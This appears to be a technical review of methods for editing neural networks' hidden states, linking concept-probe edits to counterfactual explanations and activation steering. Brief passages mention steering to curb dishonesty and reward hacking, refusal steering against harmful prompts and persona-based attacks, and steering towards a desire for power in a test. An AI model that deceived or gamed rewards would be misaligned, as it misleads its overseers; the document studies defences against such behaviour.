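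The choice of probe and distance measure also affected the curves in Laguna and colleagues' method. Small neural networks worked better as probes than linear ones on the synthetic data and animal photographs, so their extra flexibility did not make the edits fail. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance made the edits less useful, and on the animal photographs corrections even lowered AUROC slightly. Cosine distance ignores a vector's length, so the search can stretch or shrink the state without increasing the distance, which may have produced abnormal states. Laguna and colleagues conclude only that the distance should suit the network's hidden space.

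The test with a model's own answers could help separate these causes in a hidden layer. We would round the probe's predictions to yes or no, use them as the targets for one concept, then three, then all thirteen, and plot the accuracy beside the ordinary intervention curve. If accuracy fell even though no yes-or-no value had changed, the edit itself would be the cause. We could then measure how far the hidden states had moved at each step to see whether accuracy began to fall when they left the normal range.

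## What does research on counterfactual explanations offer?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to an input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have approved the loan if she earned £45,000. Researchers soon found that the smallest such changes are often unrealistic. Their remedies can be adapted to hidden layers, though some no longer serve a purpose there.

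### The same search in two places

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for a changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Laguna's objective for editing a hidden state has the same form:

| Term | Counterfactual explanation | Hidden-state edit |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | The input x′ | The hidden state z′ |
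| Function that reads it | The model f | The probe q |
| Target | The wanted decision y′ | The wanted concept values c′ |
| Penalty for missing the target | Squared error | Probe loss |
| Penalty for moving | d(x, x′) | d(z, z′) |
| Setting of λ | Raised until f(x′) is close enough to y′ | Fixed, usually at 0.8 |

If x′ reaches its target, the model's decision has changed, because f is the model. When a probe replaces the model, reaching the target with z′ changes only the probe's reading, and the later layers may not respond.

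The results also depend heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unweighted Euclidean distance, the search set race, coded as 0 or 1 in the data, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added less to the distance.

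They therefore divide each variable's change by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median, and add up the results. With this distance, the search changed the exam score and, for some students, race, but none of the grade averages. Adding up absolute changes favours solutions that alter few variables, which makes them easy to explain.

Neither benefit carries over well to a hidden layer. The weighting treats each coordinate separately, so it ignores correlations. In the earlier example of two coordinates with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, it would still rank the unusual state (2, 0) ahead of (2, 1.8). A short list of changed coordinates also explains little when the coordinates have no names.

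Wachter and colleagues knowingly ignore the links between variables. Their explanations can help people find mistakes in their records, and one wrong entry needn't mean that the others are wrong. That is a good reason to change one variable and leave the rest alone, but it doesn't apply when a doctor reports a finding that the classifier missed.

### Why the nearest change is often implausible

The same search, run on images, produces adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world", and that this matters at least as much as closeness to the original. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues used Wachter's method to change an image of a handwritten 9 so that a classifier would label it a 7. The classifier was very confident in the new label, but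 the image was almost indistinguishable from the original.

A changed input can also be implausible even when it resembles the data overall. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, imagine a house that a model values below £500,000. Increasing the number of bedrooms, but not the floor area, raises the valuation above that figure. The altered house is fairly close to the houses in the data overall, but not to those the model values above £500,000, which are also larger. A check for realism should therefore use examples that already have the new value, as with the reference states for a concept edit.

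### Pulling towards a prototype

Van Looveren and Klaise add a term to the objective that pulls the counterfactual towards typical members of the new class:

θ × ‖ENC(x′) − prototype‖²

ENC is an encoder, a network that summarises an input as a shorter list of numbers. The prototype is the average encoding of the K examples of the new class whose encodings are nearest to the original input's.

They tested this on handwritten digits, generating 1,500 counterfactuals with each version of the objective. To score the results, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, for each digit. They divided the error of the new digit's autoencoder by the error of the old digit's, so a lower ratio means a better fit to the new digit. The prototype term reduced the average ratio from 1.56 to 1.16 and the search time from 13 seconds to 3. A penalty based on one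 autoencoder for all digits reduced the ratio only to 1.36. Even with the prototype term, the average stayed above 1, which suggests that many of the counterfactuals still looked more like the old digit.

On measurements of breast tumour cells, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94. The search also changed more related measurements together, such as the average and largest radius of the cell nuclei, as we would expect if it followed correlations in the data.

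A hidden state can serve as its own encoding, so the prototype for an edema edit would be the average of the nearest recorded states from patients with edema. In the two-coordinate example, we start at (0, 0), require A to be 2, and use (2, 1.8) as the prototype. If we minimise the squared distance to the start plus θ times the squared distance to the prototype, B becomes 1.8 × θ ÷ (1 + θ). Setting θ = 0 gives the surgical edit, (2, 0). Setting θ = 1 gives (2, 0.9), which reduces the Mahalanobis distance from 4.6 to 2.9, and a very large θ gives almost (2, 1.8). The prototype term moves the edit from the surgical reading towards the evidence reading, whether or not the user wants that.

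The prototype term works much like Grant and colleagues' counterfactual latent loss, and it also needs real states with the wanted values. With a large K, the prototype averages over many states and loses what is specific to the patient. If those states lie on a curve, the average may also fall in the empty space inside it.

### Moving through dense regions

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that even a realistic counterfactual can be unattainable. They illustrate this with two candidates in dense regions of the data, and prefer the one further away because an unbroken chain of real examples leads to it. For example, telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary ignores the steps needed to get there.

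FACE builds a network of real examples by linking those that are close to each other. Each link has a cost:

cost = −log(estimated density at the midpoint) × length

A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight from the original example to a suitable endpoint. The model must assign the endpoint to the wanted class with enough confidence, and the endpoint must lie in a dense enough region. On handwritten digits, the route from a 0 to an 8 passed through gradually changing zeros. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) builds on this idea with a different model of the data.

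To use FACE in a hidden layer, we would have to link recorded states and estimate the density between them, which is very difficult in thousands of dimensions. The route would also end at another patient's state, so we would lose information, as with any such swap.

The route matters less for a hidden edit than for a mortgage applicant. When a doctor makes a correction, the later layers receive only the final state, so the straight line to it can cross a region with no examples without affecting the result. Of two equally realistic states, the one closer to the original will usually preserve more about the patient, even if no chain of examples leads there. The route matters more in steering, because an operator who gradually raises the strength may stop anywhere along it. Wurgaft and colleagues' straight paths between weekdays failed at such intermediate points.

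### Searching in a generative model's code

Another remedy is to let the search produce only realistic inputs. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, train a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn a short code into an input resembling its training data. Their method, REVISE, finds the code u for the original input x and changes it in small steps to reduce

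loss of f(G(u)) against the wanted decision + λ × distance(x, G(u))

where G turns codes into inputs. It stops when the decision changes.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on people whom a classifier expected to default on their credit card debt. For one client, a rival method that changes few attributes recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 but left the largest payment of the past six months at 110, which is impossible because the largest payment can't be smaller than the latest. REVISE changed many attributes by smaller amounts, but with one of the two classifiers it also produced an impossible result, with a latest bill of about 2,060 and a largest bill over six months of about 1,549. A generative model learns the usual relations between variables only approximately, so its output can break rules that always hold.

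In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) search a code in the same way, but for a nearby input that the model would be more certain about. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, the result might be a similar digit with its lower part redrawn.

To test the method, they fit a second generative model to real data, treat it as the truth, and train the classifier on artificial data it generates. Because they know how the data was generated, they can calculate how ambiguous each input really is and how likely each counterfactual is. If a counterfactual only exploits a weakness in the classifier, the classifier becomes more certain but the true ambiguity stays the same.

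Using a search like REVISE in a hidden layer requires a generative model of hidden states. The model's reconstruction errors would alter the state even without a concept edit, so the edited state should be compared with both the reconstructed state and the original. Antorán and colleagues' test could also be adapted, using a generator that can produce the same artificial X-ray with and without edema. This would provide a natural counterpart for every edited state, which real X-rays cannot.

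### Limits on what may change

Users of counterfactual explanations can often hold some features constant and let others change in only one direction. In *GradCFA* (2026), for example, they list the features that must stay the same and mark others as "increase" or "decrease". FACE removes links that would require an impossible change, such as becoming younger. REVISE can train its generative model to take fixed attributes as given. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) combine strict rules from experts with softer ones they infer from the data through causal analysis, and build both into a variational autoencoder.

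Such limits can leave no solution. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves this with a simple classifier. Suppose three yes-or-no features each add 1 point, a fourth that can't change subtracts 1.5, and approval takes 3 points. Anyone with the fourth feature can score at most 1.5, so they can't be approved.

Each limit has to be set through a probe, because hidden coordinates aren't features that a user can hold constant, and the limit is only as reliable as that probe. For example, when the doctor adds edema, we could hold the probe's reading for the patient's age constant, or allow the reading for lung opacity to rise but not fall. Laguna's edit already discourages changes in the other labelled concepts, but it can't impose a one-way limit.

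Strict limits can also force a very long edit. In the earlier example, the directions for politeness and formality had a cosine of 0.3, and holding one reading fixed made the edit only 5% longer. With a cosine of 0.99, the same edit would need a length of 14.2 instead of 2, and if the directions were identical, no edit would work. Edema and lung opacity could well have similar directions, so a user who requires that only edema change might get a very abnormal hidden state.

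### Concepts that would correct a mistake

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) apply the idea directly to hidden states. They supply the right answer for a misclassified image and search for the concept changes that would produce it, whereas Laguna's user supplies concept values and receives a new answer.

The method fits a linear classifier for each concept and uses the classifier's direction, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in the examples used to learn it. It then searches for an amount wᵢ of each concept i to add to the hidden state so that the later layers give the right answer, while keeping the amounts small and mostly zero. If adding "stripes" makes a zebra recognisable, faint stripes may explain the original mistake.

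Each amount has a limit. The search can't add a concept that the linear classifier already detects, or remove one that it finds absent. If the concept is absent, the most it can add is

(largest score in the examples − current score) ÷ largest score

where the score is the signed distance from the linear classifier's boundary. If the current score is −1 and the largest is 4, the limit is 1.25 units. Since each unit is 4 long, this moves the state by 5 and takes the score exactly to 4.

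Abid and colleagues set these limits for one concept at a time, so a combination can exceed them. Suppose a second concept has the same scores and its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the first. Adding both concepts up to their limits raises the first score by 5 + 2.5, to 6.5, well above anything in the examples. The limits also don't rule out strange pairings, such as edema without opacity. And because the directions come from classifiers, they are meant for detecting a concept and may work poorly for editing it.

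To test the explanations, Abid and colleagues trained 20 animal classifiers with planted shortcuts. In one, every training photograph of a dog contained snow, so the classifier often failed on dogs without snow. For 50 misclassified images per classifier, they checked whether the planted concept scored among the top three of more than 150 concepts.

| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
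| Full method | 95% |
| Adding each concept separately | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Full method on classifiers without the shortcut | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

The low score on classifiers without the shortcut is good evidence that the method detects something about the classifier and not just about the photographs. But adding the full amount of each concept in turn, without limits, worked almost as well, so this test gives little support for the limits. Abid and colleagues support the limits with individual examples. When dogs had appeared with either water or a bed in training, the method without limits attributed the mistake to a lack of water even when the image already contained some. Adding the limits lowered the score for water.

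The method also gave sensible results on medical images. Abid and colleagues took a classifier for collapsed lungs, trained only on frontal X-rays, and selected 150 side views that it misclassified. In every case, "lateral view" was the concept whose removal would help most. These tests show that the edits affect the classifier's answer in an informative way. They don't measure whether the edited states are realistic, or whether removing "lateral view" also changes what the network encodes about the lungs.

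### Changing how a model parses a sentence

Much like Laguna and colleagues, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edit hidden states with a probe in *What if This Modified That?*, but they use no distance term. They start from the original state and reduce the probe's loss until it has not improved for 5,000 steps. Only the starting point and the stopping rule limit how far the state moves.

Tucker and colleagues used sentences with two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "was" if only the dog is falling and "were" if the boy is falling too. Their probes predict the structure from the hidden states, for example by estimating how many steps separate two words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. They edited the states towards each structure in turn and checked whether the model's prediction for the missing word changed to match.

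In a version of BERT trained to fill in missing words, it did. The edits worked better with small neural network probes than with a linear one. Probes that estimated each word's depth in the diagram had no consistent effect.

Tucker and colleagues argue that their edits differ from adversarial attacks because both structures are valid readings of the sentence, but an edit toward a valid reading can still produce an unrealistic hidden state. Comparing the two edits is a better safeguard. Both start from the same state and use the same probe, so general damage would probably affect them similarly and can't easily explain why "were" is more likely after one edit than after the other.

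This comparison gave a different result for a version of BERT trained to answer questions. The probes still recovered the sentence structure well, but the answers depended more on the layer where the researchers edited the state than on the structure they chose. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the structure, though they say the result can't prove it.

Another possibility is that the edit changed the wrong copy of the information. If a network encodes edema in two places, and the probe reads one while the later layers read the other, the edit changes the probe's output but not the network's answer. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) proposes to prevent this by hiding a random part of the state from the probe at each training step, so that the probe learns to use every copy. However, a probe trained this way may also rely more on correlated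 concepts, such as the patient's posture. Redundant copies might also help explain why Laguna's edits had no effect on the untuned X-ray classifiers.

### Recent concept edits

*MANCE* (2026) applies the idea behind these remedies to hidden states. It hypothesizes that if two edits change the target concept equally, the one that stays on the manifold will preserve other concepts better. Its algorithm estimates the directions in which natural states vary around a given point and uses them to constrain the edit.

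The hypothesis can't hold for every pair of concepts. In the two-coordinate example, the edits (2, 0) and (2, 1.8) change A equally, but (2, 1.8), the more realistic edit, also moves B by 1.8, while (2, 0) leaves B unchanged. The hypothesis is more plausible for concepts unrelated to the target, which an edit might disturb only because it uses a poor direction.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* edits the hidden states of individual image patches in two steps, first removing the old concept and then adding a new one, to avoid leaving a patch that encodes both. In a photograph that the network had classified as a driveway with 69% confidence, replacing "road" with "building" changed the answer to an apartment building, with 22% confidence. Replacing "building" with "airplane" changed it to a runway, with 57% confidence. Removing the old concept alone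 didn't change the answer in either case.

Other recent methods edit concepts inside a generative model and then produce a complete new input. *scCBGM* (2026) does this for single-cell measurements. It splits a cell's representation into named concepts and unknown factors, changes only the chosen concepts, and decodes the result. Keeping the unknown factors separate preserves information that no concept covers. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) places a concept bottleneck inside an image generator, so a user can switch "smile" from 0 to 1 and get a new picture.

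### Plausible or faithful?

Altmeyer and colleagues object to methods such as REVISE because a realistic counterfactual may reflect the generative model that produced it more than the classifier. When they used REVISE to turn the 9 into a 7, the result looked much more like a real 7 than Wachter's did. But the classifier just as readily classified an almost unchanged 9 as a 7, and the realistic image hides that weakness.

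They call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the real inputs of the new class, and faithful if it is consistent with what the classifier has learned about that class. They measure implausibility as the counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the class, and unfaithfulness as its average distance from examples generated using the classifier. They generate these examples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly moving them towards a higher score for the class, adding a little noise at each step.

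Their own method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to Wachter's objective. One favours inputs to which the classifier gives a high raw score for the new class, and the other discourages inputs about which it is uncertain. They compared the methods on Californian housing data with two groups of networks. The first had ordinary training, while the second also learned to model the inputs. Lower scores are better:

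| Networks and method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary, REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary, ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also model the inputs, Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also model the inputs, REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also model the inputs, ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE made the counterfactuals far more plausible but hardly more faithful, while ECCCo made them more faithful but less plausible. For the other networks, both methods improved both plausibility and faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that a faithful counterfactual is plausible only if the classifier has learned a realistic representation of the data.

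The faithfulness measure favours ECCCo, which optimises nearly the same score used to generate the examples for that measure. On handwritten digits, unfaithfulness scores barely differed, ranging from 0.243 to 0.248 for the simplest network. Averaging distances over a whole class can also give an unrealistic point a better score than a real example. For the seven days of the week on a circle of radius 1, the average distance to the days is 1 from the empty centre but 1.25 from any actual day.

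The dispute only partly applies to hidden states. The network itself produces every real hidden state, whereas a realistic image may have little to do with what a classifier has learned. A faithful explanation of how the network normally reaches its answers therefore needs realistic states, meaning ones the network normally produces. An unrealistic edit, such as one along a dormant direction, may show only what could control the answer, even if the network doesn't normally use it.

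The objection still applies to whatever makes the edited state realistic. Suppose a researcher adds edema to a state, and a generative model then adds signs of support devices because the two usually occur together. If the classifier's answer changes, the signs of devices may be the cause. To check, the researcher can record the answer before and after the generative model's changes, and use separate probes to see which other concepts changed. A doctor may not mind the added signs if they improve the prediction, but they would spoil an experiment on edema alone.

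We could also use Altmeyer and colleagues' way of generating examples to test a probe. We would start from random states, move them towards a high edema reading, and compare the results with real states from patients with edema. If the two sets look nothing alike, the probe gives a high reading for many states that don't represent edema, and an edit needs some other constraint to keep it realistic.

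Another option is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains classifiers so that their faithful counterfactuals are also plausible and stay within limits on what can change. Laguna and colleagues' fine-tuning instead trains the later layers to use edited states, without making those states more realistic.

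## Can the geometry of an edit limit its damage?

Laguna's search measures edits by Euclidean distance, so it treats all moves of the same length alike, whatever their direction. A different distance measure can produce a different edited state, even with the same probe and target. For a linear probe, we can calculate exactly which edited state each measure produces.

### One formula, three edits

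Let δ be the vector that an edit adds to the hidden state, and suppose it has to raise the probe's reading, w·z, by an amount t. Let the cost of the edit be δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix that sets the price of moving in each direction. At the cheapest edit, no small adjustment that preserves the reading can lower the cost. This is true only if Mδ points along w, so δ must be a multiple of M⁻¹w. Scaling it to produce the required change t gives

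δ = t × M⁻¹w ÷ (wᵀM⁻¹w)

If M is the identity matrix I, the cost is squared length and the edit follows the probe's own direction, w.

If M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary states, the edit is measured by its squared Mahalanobis length, which is small for realistic combinations of values. The edit then points along Σw, which is Haufe and colleagues' pattern. For the best linear probe between two classes with the same covariance matrix, this is the direction of the mean difference, the usual steering vector. By this measure, adding that vector is therefore the most realistic way to change the best probe's reading.

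Setting M = Σ penalizes movement most in the directions where activations vary most. The reasoning is that these directions carry much of the network's information, so moving along them disturbs more features. The resulting edit points along Σ⁻¹w.

In the two-coordinate example, the probe for A has w = (1, 0), the correlation with B is 0.9, and we raise A from 0 to 2. The three choices give:

| M | Edit | Squared length | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Cost when M = Σ |
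|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | (2, 0) | 4.0 | 21.1 | 4.0 |
| Σ⁻¹ | (2, 1.8) | 7.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Σ | (2, −1.8) | 7.2 | 72.2 | 0.8 |

This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it shows that keeping activations realistic and disturbing few features can require opposite changes to B. The realistic edit raises B by 1.8, while the edit that disturbs few features lowers it by 1.8. The second edit, to (2, −1.8), has a Mahalanobis distance of about 8.5, nearly twice that of the surgical edit.

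Which edit does less harm depends on the later layers. If a later unit adds A and B, its input rises by 3.8 after the realistic edit but only 0.2 after the edit to (2, −1.8). For a unit that subtracts B from A, the increases are 0.2 and 3.8 respectively. Ordinary values of A − B have a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a rise of 3.8 could activate a unit that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

*FishBack* (2026) uses a cost that takes the later layers into account:

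M = JᵀHJ

Here J describes how a small change at the edited layer alters the final hidden state, and H describes how much a change in the final state alters the output probabilities. An edit has a low penalty if it changes the predictions little, however much it changes the hidden state. This penalty is accurate only for small edits, because J and H change as the hidden state moves. It is also zero for a shift that has no effect on the later layers' output, so the matrix may have no inverse unless one adds a small multiple of the identity.

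A user can also require several probe readings at once. With the probes as the rows of a matrix W and the wanted changes in a list t, the cheapest edit is

δ = M⁻¹Wᵀ(WM⁻¹Wᵀ)⁻¹t

If we require A to rise by 2 and B to stay the same, every choice of M gives (2, 0), because the two requirements determine both values. M affects only the dimensions that the user leaves unconstrained. But with 13 probes and a hidden state of 256 numbers, there are at least 243 such dimensions.

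### Minimising collateral damage with COAST

Nguyen and colleagues use the third kind of cost in COAST, a steering method from May 2026. Their collateral damage score, the average squared shift along other features, can be written as

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where h is the original state, x is the edited one, and Σ is the average of ffᵀ over the feature directions f. Nobody can list all of a language model's features, so they replace this matrix with the average of hhᵀ over ordinary states. (This equals the covariance matrix when the mean is zero.) A direction then counts as expensive if ordinary states have large components along it. Users can also give extra weight to features they particularly want to protect.

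COAST has two constraints that the formula above lacks. It first scales h to length 1, then considers only states x that have length 1 and a chosen cosine α with the target direction. These states are like a line of latitude on a globe, with the target direction as the pole. The search starts where a plain rotation towards the target would land, then moves along this latitude in small steps that reduce the damage score. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the search would reach the lowest possible score if the steps were infinitely small. Finally, COAST restores the state's original length.

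COAST would not give (2, −1.8), because with two coordinates only two states satisfy both constraints. Three coordinates are enough to show how it differs from rotation. Suppose all three vary equally, and only the first and third are correlated, at 0.9. The target is the first coordinate, the current state is (0, 1, 0), and α is 0.6. Plain rotation gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), while minimising the damage score gives about (0.6, 0.70, −0.38). The score falls from 0.40 to 0.18, but the Mahalanobis distance is 45% greater than with rotation. The third coordinate becomes negative, so COAST can still push a correlated concept in the opposite direction to the target.

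Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the damage score predicts real losses. They steered one 14-billion-parameter model by COAST and by plain addition at various strengths, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. The correlation between the damage score and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six. This is weaker support than it seems, because stronger steering usually increases both the damage and the size of the edit. The edit's plain squared length might have predicted the losses about as well.

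The comparison with plain rotation better isolates the effect of Σ. COAST's accuracy on the six benchmarks, averaged over steering strengths, differed from rotation's by −0.25, +0.33, −0.02 and +0.29 percentage points in four models. COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than rotation on mathematics problems in all four models, but each benchmark had only 100 questions. Its advantage over plain addition was much larger, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same steering success. Since rotation performed about as well as COAST, most of that advantage probably comes from controlling the length and angle of the state rather than from Σ.

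The difference may be small partly because the other features overlap little with the target. Nguyen and colleagues prove that plain rotation is the best choice for limiting the worst possible shift along any feature perpendicular to the target. It is also the best choice if feature directions are spread evenly.

Using M = Σ without COAST's constraints may also steer poorly. If the target direction is a mean difference, the unconstrained formula gives Σ⁻¹ times that difference, which is the direction of a good probe. Sadeghi and Becker found that such directions steer truthfulness much less effectively.

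### Keeping the length of the state

Plain rotation is a simpler constraint than COAST and needs no covariance matrix. *Angular Steering* (2025) argues for it because many language models rescale every state to a standard length before processing it at the next step. A method that adds a fixed vector needs a different strength at each layer, because the states' lengths vary and tend to grow through the network, while rotating by a given angle changes a state's direction by the same amount whatever its length.

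Angular Steering rotates states within one fixed plane. If states keep their length, removing a direction amounts to a rotation to 90 degrees, and adding a vector amounts to a rotation of less than 180 degrees. But a fixed plane limits how closely a state can align with the target. If only 30% of a state's length lies in the plane, its cosine with the target can't exceed 0.3, however far it is rotated. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is one reason Angular Steering preserved accuracy in their tests but often failed to produce the wanted behaviour. Plain rotation avoids the problem by using the plane that contains both the target and the state.

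Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the length of a state carries information about concepts by training probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven language models. Probes worked about as well on states scaled to length 1 as on the original states, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance. Changing a state's direction should therefore be enough to change these concepts.

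Preserving a state's length isn't necessarily best, because a strong rotation leaves less of that length for everything else the state encodes. Adding a multiple of the target direction avoids this shrinkage but can make the state longer. For example, if a state starts perpendicular to the target, reaching a cosine of 0.7 by addition makes it 40% longer. When Aparin and Gaintseva compared the two methods at matching cosines, addition preserved fluency and exam performance better at high strengths.

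In the earlier rotation test, making the states 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores on the steered concepts by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva propose that a longer state has more room for information besides the concept. This explanation fits poorly with models that rescale states before each step, because the next step receives the same input whatever the state's length. However, these models add the step's result to the unscaled state, so later additions change a longer state proportionally less, which may explain the benefit.

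Another comparison suggests that preserving a hidden state's length matters less than how the edit varies between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva got similar results from adding a fixed vector whether or not they restored the original length afterwards. Rotating every state by the same angle also preserves length, but it gave much higher perplexity at large strengths.

Restoring a state's original length can undo part of an edit. Suppose the current state is (0, 4) and we want the first coordinate to be at least 3. The shortest edit gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaling it back to length 4 gives (2.4, 3.2), whose first coordinate is below 3. *DIAL* (2026) makes this kind of edit, using a small network to predict the direction and threshold for each state. It then mixes the rescaled and unscaled results in proportions that the network also predicts. Only the unscaled result is guaranteed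 to reach the threshold.

### Staying within a concept's normal range

An edit can also skip any state that already has the wanted concept value. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) does this with caps and floors. A floor raises the reading along a direction only if it is below a threshold, and a cap lowers it only if it is above one. In the minimal-edit formula, a floor is the case where M = I and t is the shortfall, with no edit if there is no shortfall.

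Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, set the limits from the readings of real examples. They trained a linear probe to tell a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones, and edited only the tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary. One of their methods moves each of these tokens to a target reading:

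target = mean reading of the honest answers + α × their standard deviation

The other method reflects the token across the boundary, so a token just below the boundary moves only slightly.

Suppose the honest answers have a mean reading of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the dishonest ones have a mean of −2, and the boundary is at 0. A fixed vector as long as the gap between the means adds 4 to every reading. With α = 1, the methods give:

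| Reading before | Fixed vector | Floor at 0 | Target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed vector pushes the last token to a reading six standard deviations above the honest mean, although it needed no correction.

When Herbster and colleagues instructed two large language models to be dishonest or dismissive, all three of their methods (the fixed vector, the target and the reflection) largely restored honesty and compassion. The fixed vector damaged general performance the most and led to the most repetition in long conversations, while reflection did the least damage. On a separate honesty benchmark, the target method raised a Llama model's score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and reflection raised it to 75.5%.

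The target method's one notable failure was a loss of general performance when it steered the Llama model towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues traced this to neutral text, such as exam questions, whose tokens had readings near or below the boundary. The probe had learned to separate honest from dishonest answers, so its boundary had no particular meaning for text that was neither. The target method moved neutral tokens that were just below the boundary all the way into the honest range, while reflection barely moved them. A range taken from one kind of text can therefore be wrong for another.

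*The Assistant Axis* (2026) sets its limit at the 25th percentile of readings along a direction associated with a model's usual assistant persona. The best setting from a sweep over layers and thresholds reduced harmful responses to persona-based attacks by about 60% while preserving performance on four benchmarks. Because this is the best result from the sweep, it may be somewhat optimistic.

These limits control only the target's own reading, so they could still allow the unusual state (2, 0) in the two-coordinate example. Applying a floor along Σw instead of w would reach the same reading through a more realistic combination of coordinates.

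### Making the edit vanish on ordinary inputs

Sometimes an operator wants to steer only certain inputs, as when a model should refuse harmful requests but answer all others normally. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different shift for each state:

edited state = h + λ × Δh

One method requires the change Δh in a hidden state to be close to zero when the prompt is harmless and close to a refusal vector r when the prompt is harmful.

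To meet the first requirement, Sheng and colleagues record many states from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these states have almost no component, called the null space of the recorded states. They project each state onto these directions before applying the rest of Δ, which reduces harmless states to roughly zero, so they receive almost no shift. They then fit the rest of Δ by least squares so that the harmful states receive a shift close to r.

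(Grant and colleagues' null space is different. It contains shifts that later layers ignore, whereas this one contains directions that harmless states don't use.)

For example, suppose states from harmless prompts vary in their first two coordinates and always have 0 in the third, while states from harmful prompts have 0.5 there. A matrix that computes the shift as 2r times the third coordinate moves the harmful states by r and leaves the harmless ones alone. But the state from a harmless prompt unlike any in the recorded set might have 0.1 there and would then shift by 0.2r, so the protection depends on how well the recorded prompts represent future ones.

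In plots of two principal components, the harmless states barely moved under AlphaSteer but shifted clearly under an earlier method. Such plots can miss shifts in other directions, but Sheng and colleagues also found that AlphaSteer largely preserved the model's performance on general tasks. The constraint doesn't make the edit to a harmful prompt's state more realistic, since that state still moves by about r. It also offers little to a doctor, who has already chosen which patient's state to correct.

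A null space can also be used to restrict the shift itself. In a language model's attention heads, each token produces a "query" that the model compares with "keys" from earlier tokens to set how much attention each one receives. A steering vector can change the queries and so redirect attention away from relevant parts of the prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the components of the steering vector that cause most of this redirection. On a test of steering towards a desire for power, these components made up a small part of the vector's length, which helps explain why the method kept over 95% of the original steering effect. The constraint would presumably weaken the effect more if the wanted behaviour depended on redirecting attention.

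### Erasing a concept with the least change

The methods so far move individual states. Concept erasure instead aims to remove a concept from a whole collection of states, for instance so that a classifier can't use a person's gender. Kumar and colleagues showed that repeatedly deleting probe directions does this badly. *LEACE* (2023) solves the problem exactly for linear classifiers. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average state. Of all edits that multiply states by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest average squared change.

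For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

z′ = z − Δμ × (w·(z − μ)) ÷ (w·Δμ)

where μ is the mean of all the states, Δμ is the difference between the two class means, and w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. LEACE measures the concept with a probe's direction and removes it along the mean difference. This is the same as the minimal edit with M = Σ⁻¹, with t chosen to bring each state's reading to the average.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the mean difference points along (1, 0.9). LEACE moves (2, 1.8) to (0, 0) and (2, 0) to (0, −1.8). In both cases it sets A to 0 and subtracts from B the 1.8 predicted from A, which leaves B uncorrelated with the concept.

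*LEACE* also proves that the same eraser makes the smallest edit, whichever M is used to measure it. The table above shows three different edits because each only had to change one probe's reading. An edit with M = I could set A to 0 without changing B, but the concept could still be read from B. An eraser has to remove the concept from every coordinate, and it can do so only by making the class means coincide. This requirement fixes the direction of the edit, and the best way to treat the remaining differences between states is the same for every M.

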